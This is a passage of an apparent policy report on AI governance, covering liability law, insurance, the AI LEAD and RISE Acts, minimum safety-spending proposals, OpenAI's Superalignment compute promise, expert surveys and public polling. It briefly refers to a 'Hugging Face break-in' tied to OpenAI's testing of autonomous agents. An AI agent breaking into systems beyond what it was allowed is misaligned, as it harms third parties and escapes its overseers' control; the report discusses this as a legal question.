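Nobody can sue an AI agent, which has no legal personality and owns nothing. Employers are generally liable for what their employees do at work, but that rule was made for human employees. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiff must still prove the rest of the case.

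AB 316 doesn't divide responsibility among the company that trained the model, the one that built the agent and the customer who gave it a task. The Hugging Face incident is simpler, because OpenAI filled all three roles. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that state attorneys general filed eight suits against OpenAI on 14 October, and that Iowa's includes a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents. That claim could lead to one of the first rulings on this kind of conduct.

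### When the harm exceeds what a company owns

Clear answers to these questions would still leave the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $500 billion in harm:

expected harm = 0.001 × $500 billion = $500 million a year

If the developer has only $50 billion to lose, a court can't collect more than that:

expected cost to the developer = 0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million a year

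A precaution that removed the risk for $200 million a year would be well worth it to society, but it would cost the shareholders four times what they stood to gain. Strict liability doesn't change this, because the developer would go bankrupt either way.

Compulsory insurance could give the developer more reason to prevent harm. An insurer covering the full $500 billion would charge at least $500 million a year, and the developer could lower its premium by making the model safer. The insurer would have to inspect the developer's work, though, because an insured company has less reason to be careful. Requiring only $20 billion of cover would achieve much less, raising the developer's expected cost from $50 million to about $70 million.

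In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts make AI companies pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system caused a modest harm that could easily have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, to reflect the worse harm that the company could never have paid for. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that requirement. He also supports compulsory insurance, and strict liability for advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives.

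In the example, the developer ignores $450 million of the expected harm each year. Suppose it also has a 2% chance each year of causing a near miss that leads to a successful lawsuit. The punitive damages would need to be:

$450 million / 0.02 = $22.5 billion

The developer could pay this and would now have a reason to consider the whole risk. But if the chance of such a lawsuit were below 0.9% a year, the necessary award would exceed $50 billion and the judgment-proof problem would return. Weil's approach therefore depends on near misses being much more common than catastrophes, and on people finding out about the near misses.

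A court would also have to estimate how likely a catastrophe had been and how much harm it would have done. Experts disagree widely about both, and a tenfold error in the probability would produce roughly a tenfold error in the award.

The Constitution also limits punitive damages. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. At nine times, a punitive award of $22.5 billion would require $2.5 billion in compensation, which is too much harm for the case to count as a near miss. In Philip Morris v. Williams (2007), the Court also barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the case. A statute could instead set a charge for dangerous conduct, but punitive damages have the advantage of needing no new law.

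Large awards for near misses would also give companies a strong reason to hide them. That would undermine incident reporting.

### What insurers will cover

American insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from ordinary business liability policies with optional standard clauses since January 2026. Verisk, which writes policy forms for much of the industry, drafted the clauses. One excludes bodily injury, property damage and claims such as defamation, while a narrower one excludes only claims such as defamation. W. R. Berkley, a large insurer, has drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes.

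Specialists sell some of the missing cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling policies backed by Lloyd's of London underwriters. That same year, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company started combining insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard. Its policies offered up to $50 million in cover, one ten-thousandth of the $500 billion in the example. Policies from these companies suit smaller losses, such as those a business faces when its chatbot gives a customer bad advice.

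Insurers are wary of larger risks because they have few past claims to base prices on. One faulty model could also harm thousands of customers at once, and insurance works best when losses are independent. According to the nonprofits' complaint, Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A law requiring full coverage could therefore amount to a ban on frontier development. Few legislators would vote for that, though some supporters of the law might welcome it.

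American nuclear law offers one model for insuring AI harm. Private insurers wouldn't cover a major reactor accident, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Today each reactor site must carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all American reactors contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Liability is capped at that total, and Congress has promised to consider further help for victims.

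Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends a scheme for frontier AI similar to the nuclear industry's, with strict but limited liability and compulsory insurance. Companies would share the payments, which would give each a reason to monitor its competitors' safety. But the nuclear scheme spreads the bill across more than 90 American reactors, and there are only a handful of frontier developers. Those developers are richer than most utilities, yet a fund the size of the nuclear one would cover only about 3% of a $500 billion disaster. Taxpayers or victims would bear the rest, so capping liability to make the risk insurable would leave part of the judgment-proof problem unsolved.

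### The AI LEAD Act and the RISE Act

Congress could settle some of the disputed questions by statute. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025 to protect some developers from lawsuits. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act to make it easier to sue.

| | AI LEAD Act | RISE Act |
|---|---|---|
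| Main change | Treats AI systems as products and creates a federal right to sue over defects | Protects developers from civil liability when professionals use their AI to serve clients |
| Conditions and limits | Plaintiffs must still prove a defect and causation | Developers must publish technical information and keep it current; no protection for recklessness or fraud |
| Who gains most | Injured users and their families | Developers of tools for doctors, lawyers and other professionals |
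| Status | Not law | Not law |

Supporters of the AI LEAD Act say that AI companies should face the same rules as makers of cars or medicines, and that the prospect of damages will make them design safer systems. Opponents fear that lawsuits over unpredictable outputs will burden small developers and slow useful products. The bill would resolve the dispute over whether AI is a product, but defendants could still argue that the Constitution protects the output as speech. The bill does not require insurance, so it would do little about catastrophes whose damages exceed a company's assets.

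Lummis argues that a doctor or lawyer who understands a tool's limits should be responsible for its use, and that developers who disclose those limits deserve legal certainty. This is reasonable when the professional can check the tool's output, but weaker when the error is hidden in the model, because the professional would be held responsible for a fault that only the developer could find. The patient or client would also lose the chance to recover damages from the developer, who is the richer defendant.

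States have proposed similar arrangements. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, offered developers a defence against some injury claims if a state-approved private body had certified them, much as Ball recommends. Victims would bear their own losses if the certifier's standards were too low.

The RISE Act and the AI LEAD Act will both lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Durbin and Lummis are retiring from the Senate that day, so each bill will need a new lead sponsor, though Hawley could reintroduce the AI LEAD Act with another Democrat. Democrats won control of the next Congress in November 2026, and many of them want to regulate AI (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). That probably helps the AI LEAD Act more than the RISE Act, but President Trump could veto either. The duty of care discussed in the Senate's autumn talks could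 also help plaintiffs by giving courts a federal standard of care, if the final text lets injured people sue under it.

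## Minimum spending on AI safety

A spending requirement would set a minimum that each developer must spend on preventing harm, whereas liability leaves the amount up to the developer. It is the least developed of the five measures and so far seems to exist only in proposals and voluntary promises.

### The call for a third of research budgets

In October 2023, 25 researchers called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Their paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), appeared in *Science* the following May. It cited estimates that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. It argued that developers can make a model more capable by training a bigger one, but can't solve most safety problems that way. Few people had worked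 on those problems, so more research might produce results. Without that research, developers would have to release unsafe systems or fall behind competitors willing to take the risk.

These are reasons to spend more, but they don't show what fraction to spend. The share of publications is also a poor guide to the share of money, because companies keep much of their research private and some papers cost far more than others. Bengio and colleagues wanted safety funding to be comparable to capability funding, but gave no calculation to support a third rather than a quarter or a half.

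The appeal for companies to spend at least a third of their budget on safety also doesn't define that budget, which could cover only researchers' pay or also the computing power for experiments and for training the final model. Nor does it specify who would check the figures. Its list of research areas runs from understanding a model's inner workings to defending against cyberattacks and reducing bias, so two companies could each spend a third on almost entirely different work. A law would have to settle these details, which an appeal can leave open.

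### OpenAI's 20% promise

OpenAI had made a more specific promise three months earlier, in July 2023, when it announced a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. Its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024).

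One person familiar with the team told Kahn that nobody ever explained how to calculate the 20%. Suppose OpenAI had 100,000 chips in July 2023 (an invented number). The promise could have meant any of these:

- 20% each year, or 20,000 chips for four years
- 5% each year, or 5,000 chips for four years
- 1% or 2% for three years, and most of the computing power in the fourth

The words "to date" also fixed the total at its July 2023 level. If OpenAI had 800,000 chips by 2027, the team would have received only 2.5% of them, even on the most generous reading.

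Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received close to 20%. The team got its chips through a company budget that was reset every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for more between resets. Several sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive and then lost influence after Altman's return. Another said the shortage had existed from the start. That source said the team had to drop its more ambitious ideas, though it did publish some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

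A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. This could be consistent with the third reading, which left most of the computing power until 2027. But OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, days after Sutskever's departure, and reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. Leike resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By August, eight more researchers had left, including co-founder John Schulman, according to Fortune (2024).

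OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, publicly thanked Leike and said OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work. They described an approach with more testing of models under development and less theory about future ones. Kahn doesn't report them giving a figure for computing power.

OpenAI could have moved the work to other teams and still used the promised computing power there. Outsiders couldn't check, because the company didn't disclose its total computing power or how much each team got. Staff who knew the numbers had reason to stay silent, because departing employees had to sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares for criticising the company. Altman said he hadn't known about that term, and that OpenAI had never enforced it and was removing it. Kahn's anonymous sources gave consistent accounts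 and Leike complained publicly, which is good evidence that the team lacked computing power, though the exact percentage is less certain.

California's SB 53 could now make such a promise enforceable, but only if the developer chose to include it in its published safety framework.

### Safety research that also improves the product

Even an inspector with full access to a company's accounts would have to decide which research counts as safety work. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) counts testing, interpretability (the study of how a model works internally) and alignment, which means getting a model to aim at what its developer wants. A model that follows its developer's intentions more closely may be safer, but it is also a better product, so companies have a commercial reason to pay for some of this work even without a required minimum.

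In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues examined whether common safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general ability. Across dozens of chat models, they calculated how strongly scores on each safety benchmark correlated with the models' general capabilities and training compute. The correlation was high for many of the benchmarks, which means a developer can improve its scores on them just by building a more capable model. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting such general improvements as progress on safety.

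A safety benchmark that correlates weakly with general capabilities may still measure something unimportant, as the paper acknowledges. Work on a benchmark with a high correlation can also be useful, since a model that makes fewer medical errors harms fewer people, whatever produced the improvement. But a spending requirement is supposed to pay for research that companies would otherwise neglect, and they are least likely to neglect work that also makes their models more capable. A regulator could use the correlations to exclude some of that work, but only where the research has a benchmark.

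In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a regulator who must fix how a developer divides its computing power before knowing how well safety research works. Gan tried 13 versions of the technology. In the ten where safety research didn't speed up capability research, the catastrophe risk under the fixed division was within 0.28 percentage points of the lowest risk under any of the simple rules tested.

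The other three were harder. In one main case, the regulator's worst error was 5.9 points. Learning beforehand whether safety research also advanced capability removed that error, but learning whether safety research was weak didn't reduce it. The risks in the model are assumptions, so these numbers aren't forecasts. But they suggest that a regulator should learn to identify which safety research also advances capability before it tries to measure how well the research works.

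### Current spending, and a third of Anthropic's

Anthropic estimates that about 6% of its research computing power goes to safety. Gan points out that the estimate rests on best-effort labels for a single week. Anthropic plans its computing power as one pool, not by individual task, so even the company may not have a more reliable figure.

The documents Anthropic filed in late 2026 to sell shares to the public contain firmer numbers on total spending. Its quarterly results are unaudited (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026), but a company can face lawsuits and penalties for misleading investors. Anthropic also needs the filing to attract those investors, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

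Computing costs give a rough idea of what a third would mean. Gan reports that Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. Paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its computing costs in the first half of the year, which leaves at least 73%:

0.73 × $5.56 billion ≈ $4.06 billion

$4.06 billion / 3 ≈ $1.35 billion a quarter, or $5.4 billion a year

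This only approximates the research budget. The $4.06 billion includes free users and the company's internal use of its models, and it leaves out researchers' salaries. The yearly figure also assumes no growth, although Anthropic's quarterly computing costs had quadrupled over the previous year. If 6% of the $4.06 billion now goes to safety, Anthropic spends about $240 million a quarter on it and would have to spend five to six times as much.

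A different definition changes the result considerably. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports total operating expenses of $17.5 billion for that quarter, a third of which would be $5.8 billion. But the total includes the cost of serving customers and $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations, which are not AI research.

If Anthropic spent $5.4 billion a year on safety, that would be about 540 times the budget of the US government's testing centre and nearly 70 times that of Britain's institute. Both bodies mainly test models that other organisations have built, so the budgets aren't directly comparable. But enforcement would be hard, because a centre with $10 million a year could hardly check how Anthropic had spent $5.4 billion.

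| Figure | How firmly it is known |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: at least 73% of computing costs not for paying customers, first half of 2026 | Fairly firm; Gan derived it from the company's filing, but it isn't all research |
| Anthropic: about 6% of research computing power on safety | Weak; the company's own labels for one week |
| OpenAI: 1% to 2% of computing power for the Superalignment team, 2023–24 | Moderate; a press investigation, broadly supported by Kahn's sources |
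| OpenAI: about 25 Superalignment staff, May 2024 | Fairly firm, but old and limited to one team |
| US testing centre: $10 million a year | Fairly firm; reported by the Associated Press |
| British institute: roughly $80 million a year | Approximate; calculated from the same report |

Philanthropists pay for much of the AI safety research done outside companies. In early 2025 the foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, planned to award about $40 million for technical safety research over five months. That figure is one funder's plan, so it is a poor estimate of total giving in 2026.

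Staff numbers are becoming less informative too. Rijo quotes Anthropic's warning that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress. If models do much of the research, a small team with many chips could do more than a large team with few chips.

### Where the computing power would come from

A company can meet a quota for safety research by slowing its capability research or by serving customers less. Gan's model starts with 50% of computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. If safety had to receive a third of all research computing power, the developer could comply in at least two ways:

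| | Capability research | Safety research | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| Capability research gives way | 36.7% | 18.3% | 45% |
| Customers give way | 50% | 25% | 25% |

If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, the first way would initially slow capability research by about 14%. The second wouldn't slow it, but customers would lose almost half their share. A quota that sets only the ratio lets the company choose between them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes a minimum share for safety research and another for customers, which would limit the second option.

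Gan finds that when capability research uses a modest share of computing power, taking computing power from customers is usually the cheaper way to reduce risk. Above a share of about 64%, slowing capability research usually becomes cheaper. Anthropic's figure of 73% therefore suggests slowing capability research, though its true research share could be below 64%. The result also depends heavily on how much value customers would lose, which Gan had to assume.

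The timing of safety research also affects the risk. In a scenario that begins with a 75% risk of catastrophe, a constant increase in safety research lowers the risk to 58%. Concentrating the research early lowers it to 51% for the same loss of service to customers, because early discoveries protect every later model. A flat yearly quota misses that extra reduction, and under the back-loaded reading of OpenAI's promise, most of the work would have come at the end.

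### Quota, levy, tax credit or grant

Governments could increase safety spending in several ways. The objections in the table are the ones each group would be likely to raise.

| Instrument | Law needed | How people could game it | Likely objectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending quota | A statute defining the budget and the work that counts | Relabelling product work as safety; paying inflated prices within the same company | Developers, especially if foreign rivals are exempt |
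| Levy for independent research | A tax law and a body to distribute the money | Moving revenue or training to another country; cutting the company's own safety work to pay the levy | Developers and opponents of new taxes |
| Tax credit | A change to tax law | Claiming credit for work already planned | Critics of subsidies for rich companies |
| Public grants | Usually just a budget decision | Presenting capability research as safety research | Legislators who want lower spending |

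American health insurers already face a spending quota. Since 2011 the Affordable Care Act has required them to spend at least 80% or 85% of premiums, depending on the market, on medical care and improving its quality. Insurers that spend less must refund the difference to customers. Most of the spending on care goes to hospitals and doctors, whose bills an inspector can check. Under a similar quota for safety research, an AI developer would mostly pay its own staff and use its own chips, so the inspector would depend on the company's description of the work. The White House accord doesn't help with this problem because, as Gan notes, it sets no amount of computing power for safety research.

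A levy avoids much of the classification problem, because the company hands over the money and someone else chooses the research. In April 2025, Britain replaced voluntary donations from gambling companies with a compulsory levy, and a fifth of the proceeds pays for research. A 1% levy on Anthropic's revenue of almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 would have raised about $170 million, twice what Britain's AI institute gets in a year.

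Governments could instead tax AI chips, which come from few suppliers. Gan mentions a 2025 paper in which Jones asks whether such a tax should fund safety research. In the United States, Congress would have to pass a federal tax, and an EU-wide tax would generally need every member government's agreement. Even with this funding, independent researchers would still need permission to study the most advanced models.

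A tax credit would meet less resistance from companies because it pays them. But the government would have to distinguish safety research from other research, as it would under a quota, and it would pay for some research that companies had already planned. An ordinary credit is also worth little to a company that owes no tax. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, so the credit could lose most of its value just when the company was looking for costs to cut. Paying the credit in cash would solve this but cost taxpayers more.

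Grants face the fewest legal obstacles, since governments already fund research. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute and its partners launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for outside researchers. But grants leave developers free to spend as little as they like on safety. Bengio and colleagues also suggest prizes and advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product that meets its requirements once somebody develops it. Both pay for results, so developers gain less by relabelling other work as safety research. However, they work only if the government can specify beforehand what a successful safety method must do.

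## What the measures depend on and who supports them

A quota for safety spending can't work until someone defines safety research. Most of the other measures also depend on things that may not exist when a legislature passes the law. A measure can't operate at all without some of these, but others only make it work better, so a legislature can go ahead without them and accept a weaker start.

### Which measures need others

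| Measure | Can't work without | Works better with |
|---|---|---|
| Audit duty | A definition of covered developers; access to evidence; people able to do the audit | An agreed standard; a body that licenses auditors |
| Compute threshold | A way to count compute; an office to notify | Records from cloud companies; a power to update the threshold |
| Regulator with compulsory powers | A statute; money; skilled staff | Incident reports; audit findings |
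| Incident reporting | A definition of an incident; an office to receive reports | A power to investigate |
| Liability | A harm that the law compensates; a defendant able to pay | An agreed standard of care; audit records; insurance |
| Spending quota | A definition of safety research; access to company accounts | A way to tell whether the research works |

Auditors can report facts without an agreed standard, but they need one to say whether a company has passed. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in with seven questions and no standard, and New York City requires audits of hiring software without setting a pass mark. A law that let developers release a model only after passing an audit would therefore need a standard.

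A court can also decide a case without an agreed standard of care, as a Georgia court did when it ruled for OpenAI in a case over ChatGPT's false claims about a radio host. But nobody can predict such rulings well, so developers can learn little from the threat of damages about which precautions to take.

A regulator can write rules without incident reports, though the rules will probably be worse. Incident reporting requires an office to receive the reports, but that office needn't be a new regulator. California gave the job to its emergency services office. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine cases from safety-critical industries and compares reporting systems run by regulators with those run by agencies that don't regulate. It sensibly treats learning from the reports as a separate design problem, since rules won't improve if the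 office only stores the reports.

Audits can help produce the standards they lack. Brundage and colleagues point out that British and American government testers found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. An auditor who works with several companies can also spot shared weaknesses and pass on good methods. Legislators who wait for a finished standard before requiring any audits may therefore delay the standard as well.

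### What the proposals take for granted

Narayanan and colleagues recorded which of these pieces each of their five American proposals assumed. Four assumed that government staff could do technical work such as setting standards, and four assumed that there were outside auditors with enough capacity and access. All five relied on safety standards or frameworks and on some exchange of information between developers, users and government. Three relied on a framework for reporting incidents. The proposals agreed much less on which safety techniques work.

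The researchers advise policymakers to invest in what several proposals need, because this helps whichever proposal becomes law. They also warn that introducing several policies at once could overburden the people they all depend on. For example, the White House accord, the Illinois safety law and the FRONTIER Act would all draw on the same small group of auditing firms.

Audits are also common in the wider literature. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) found testing or auditing in 12 of 13 documents that list ways to reduce AI risk. The paper acknowledges that the number of mentions doesn't show how important a measure is or how many companies have adopted it.

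Treaty proposals assume even more, since many would use test results to decide whether a developer may continue building or release a model. Scholefield and colleagues report that nobody yet knows how to make such tests valid, reliable and comprehensive, and that rewording the questions can change a model's results significantly. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its tests can't certify a system as safe. A treaty that based permission on such tests would therefore set a strict requirement that nobody can currently meet.

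Compute thresholds in a treaty would need a standing body to revise them. Heim and Koessler suggest revisions as often as every couple of months, while one treaty proposal has governments meet at least once a year. Some proposals also reserve the largest training runs for an international laboratory, which governments would first have to agree to build. American voters are divided even on whether to cooperate. Fox News (2026) polled 1,002 registered voters in May 2026 and found that six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted to act independently.

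Scholefield and colleagues would start with steps that countries can take now and leave room in the treaty for later research. Ansari gives similar advice on computing power, suggesting that countries agree now on standards for chip registries and customer checks, because more ambitious mechanisms will later need the same institutions.

### What experts think is desirable and feasible

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a spring 2023 survey that invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities, non-profits and other organisations to rate 50 safety practices. Fifty-one (55%) replied. On average, 85% agreed that leading AI companies should adopt a given practice. Agreement reached 98% for outside audits of models, and nobody disagreed that a significant share of staff should work on safety rather than capability. Experts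 at AI companies agreed more, on average, than academics did.

The researchers picked people who already worked on AI safety and governance, so the sample probably overstates support among AI experts in general. They also asked what companies should do, but not what the law should require or whether anyone could make it work.

Two later studies also examined this using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and get feedback from the organisers between rounds. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) had 24 American experts in AI technology and policy rate 11 kinds of measure in early 2025. Their summary gives no response rate. The panel was unsure whether most measures were desirable or feasible, and grew more sceptical about feasibility with each round. It considered voluntary safety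 standards and incentives to find and disclose risks the most promising, and mandatory audits and mandatory safety standards among the least.

This result is compatible with the 98% from 2023, because an expert can want every company to have an audit and still doubt that the government could require one. The panel also answered before the Hugging Face break-in and before Illinois required audits, so its view of what is politically possible may be out of date. It expected no comprehensive federal action for five to ten years, so Romanosky and colleagues suggested concentrating on measures that don't need federal action. Since then, three states have passed safety laws, while Congress has passed none.

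The European study, *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025), invited 203 people in 2024, and 29 (14%) took part in at least one of its two rounds. Most were academics, policymakers or think-tank staff, and hardly any came from industry. In the first round, 86% of respondents wanted strong global institutions for AI by 2030, but only 28% thought them likely. In the second round, 80% opposed continuing to rely on industry self-regulation through standards and codes of practice.

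The Ojanen panel also rated what would keep the EU's AI Act effective as the technology changes. It ranked having enough resources for enforcement first, ahead of how the Act defines AI or classifies risks. The percentages are rough because the panel was so small, but the EU later began enforcing its rules on general-purpose models with a unit of 36 people.

The largest recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks, but not about which measures are feasible. The experts put most of the responsibility on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies, and judged users and the public to be the most exposed. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, within five years if nobody took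 further precautions. With practical precautions, five risks still exceeded 10%. These estimates are opinions, not measured frequencies, but they suggest that many experts expect achievable measures to help without being enough.

### Public support and the missing votes

In polls, Americans strongly support several of the measures. The table combines two polls from June 2026, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) of 1,690 adults and the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) of 1,007 likely voters. Words in quotation marks are the pollsters' own.

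| Measure | Poll | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make companies "publicly disclose the results of safety testing" for their "most powerful AI systems" | Verasight | 89% | 11% |
| Require independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment | Verasight | 89% | 11% |
| Let the federal government block the release of a system found to pose a risk | Verasight | 80% | 6% strongly against |
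| Required government review, rather than voluntary review | AI Policy Institute | 65% | 22% |
| Safety standards led by government, rather than by companies | AI Policy Institute | 62% | 24% |
| Bar states from regulating AI | AI Policy Institute | 16% | 70% would let states act, at least for now |

Support depends a good deal on how the question is worded. The AI Policy Institute, which took its sample from people who had signed up for online surveys, found that 57% would ban a local data centre if the alternative was one with no AI rules, but only 38% would if the alternative came with safety rules. Its question on mandatory standards mentioned preventing bioweapons, a goal few people would oppose. The institute's report has no figures on support for liability or minimum safety spending.

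Poll questions also leave out the details that divide legislators. Someone who supports "independent review" doesn't have to decide who pays the reviewer, what happens after a bad result or which state laws remain in force. Preemption of state laws was the least popular idea in the survey, yet many Republicans want it in return for federal rules. A compromise is conceivable because half of the respondents would let states regulate only until Congress passes a law, but the coalition that wrote to the Senate in September wants states to keep their powers even after that.

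Voters also give neither party much reason to hurry. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). But 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. Politicians therefore can't count on winning votes from the other side by acting on AI, and may not lose any by doing nothing.

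Distrust of the companies has a more direct effect. In the Verasight poll, 43% said that rules proposed by the AI industry were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9% said they were mainly to protect the public. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) describes the same suspicion among investors and officials. When the heads of leading AI companies backed a slowdown in September, critics replied that it would preserve those companies' lead. The White House adviser David Sacks has repeatedly called such proposals "regulatory capture".

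Olson says the critics also distrust many of the evaluators, because these evaluators employ former staff of the AI companies or accept free use of the companies' models. People widely agree that somebody should oversee AI, but they agree much less on whom to trust. Support for Amodei's plan from other AI companies may have made some of its opponents more suspicious. Olson also thinks that many businesses might revolt if new rules restricted the cheap open models from China that some American companies use.

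### Three views on what should come first

The expert group that Governor Newsom appointed in California favoured gathering information early. Its June 2025 report recommended developer disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside assessment. The strongest argument for starting with information is that companies know far more about their models than any government does. The report cited tobacco companies, which delayed regulation for decades by hiding what they knew about the harm from smoking. Information is also useful whichever danger proves most serious, whereas a detailed safety rule may target the wrong one.

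The reply is that a government learns only what the law makes companies reveal, as California found after the Hugging Face break-in. But this objection is stronger against SB 53 than against the report, which had also recommended outside assessment.

Others want binding rules at once. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* calls for standards, audits by certified outsiders, and serious civil and criminal penalties. It dismisses industry self-regulation as somewhere between naive and arrogant. The best argument for urgency is that delay can make later regulation harder. One expert on the European panel warned that if regulators wait until a technology is widely used, the market may settle into an unsafe state that is harder to change. Another said that AI companies had promised Britain early access to their models but had not provided it.

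Passing a law doesn't create the technology or standards it depends on. Ansari argues that rules which depend on unfinished technology are unenforceable and damage the regulator's credibility. Penalties for failing an audit would be similarly hard to enforce until auditors agree on what counts as failing. This objection doesn't apply to binding rules that need no new science, such as a duty to report incidents or to give auditors access.

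The third position is to wait for clearer evidence of harm. The members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 called the concerns behind it hypothetical, and the Czech government said it had too little experience of AI injuries to judge the EU's liability proposal. People who argue for waiting say that premature rules would lose benefits such as faster drug discovery and give China an advantage. A rule based on a wrong guess can also be hard to repeal once companies and officials have organised their work around it.

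This position is more convincing if its supporters say what evidence would change their minds. Scholefield and colleagues report Righetti's suggestion that researchers design tests whose results would persuade both policymakers and the public, such as a randomised trial of whether people without expertise could make a biological weapon with a model's help. A clear finding that they could would justify a step as drastic as pausing development.

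Miotti and Wasil reply that developers should have to show that their models are safe, rather than governments having to show that they are dangerous. Who has the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor, because that side then loses. Waiting for better evidence also carries a particular risk with catastrophes, since the clearest evidence would come from the catastrophe itself. People who want to wait still need a way to learn about smaller harms, so their view gives them little reason to oppose incident reporting.

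### How a first step can help or block the next

A weak measure can make a stronger one easier to introduce. Schuett and colleagues describe a common path from practice to law, in which companies try different methods, some become best practice, standards bodies write these down, and legislators make them compulsory. Safety frameworks followed roughly this path to SB 53. A company that already pays for a precaution also has less reason to resist a law that makes its rivals pay for it too.

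But a weak measure can also become a reason to do nothing more, as in commercial spaceflight. In 2004 the US Congress let companies carry paying passengers if they explained the risks and the passengers consented in writing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept its power to protect people on the ground, but Congress barred it from making rules to protect the people on board, with narrow exceptions, such as after a death or serious injury. The ban was meant to last eight years, while the industry gained experience and developed its own standards.

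Congress extended the ban in 2012. In October 2014 a pilot died when Virgin Galactic's spacecraft broke apart on a test flight, and a year later Congress extended the ban again, to October 2023. It also ordered an independent study of whether the industry was ready for a safety framework that might include regulation. The research organisation RAND studied the industry's progress in adopting voluntary standards and recommended letting the ban expire. Congress instead passed several short extensions, and in 2024 it moved the expiry date to January 2028, lengthening the original eight-year ban to 23 years.

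The case for waiting to regulate commercial spaceflight persisted because the technology kept changing. A 2023 SpaceNews article pointed out that SpaceX and Blue Origin used different capsules while Virgin Galactic flew a vehicle more like an aeroplane, so one set of rules was unlikely to suit them all. AI companies could make the same argument at any time, because their models also differ and keep changing.

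The voluntary standards did no harm and gave the FAA something to build on. The ban that came with them blocked regulation, and its expiry date gave little protection because Congress could keep postponing it. A later Congress could have extended the three-year preemption in the June draft of the House AI bill in the same way. The July bill's preemption is open-ended and wouldn't need extending, but it would replace state duties with federal ones, whereas spacecraft passengers got only a warning and a form to sign.
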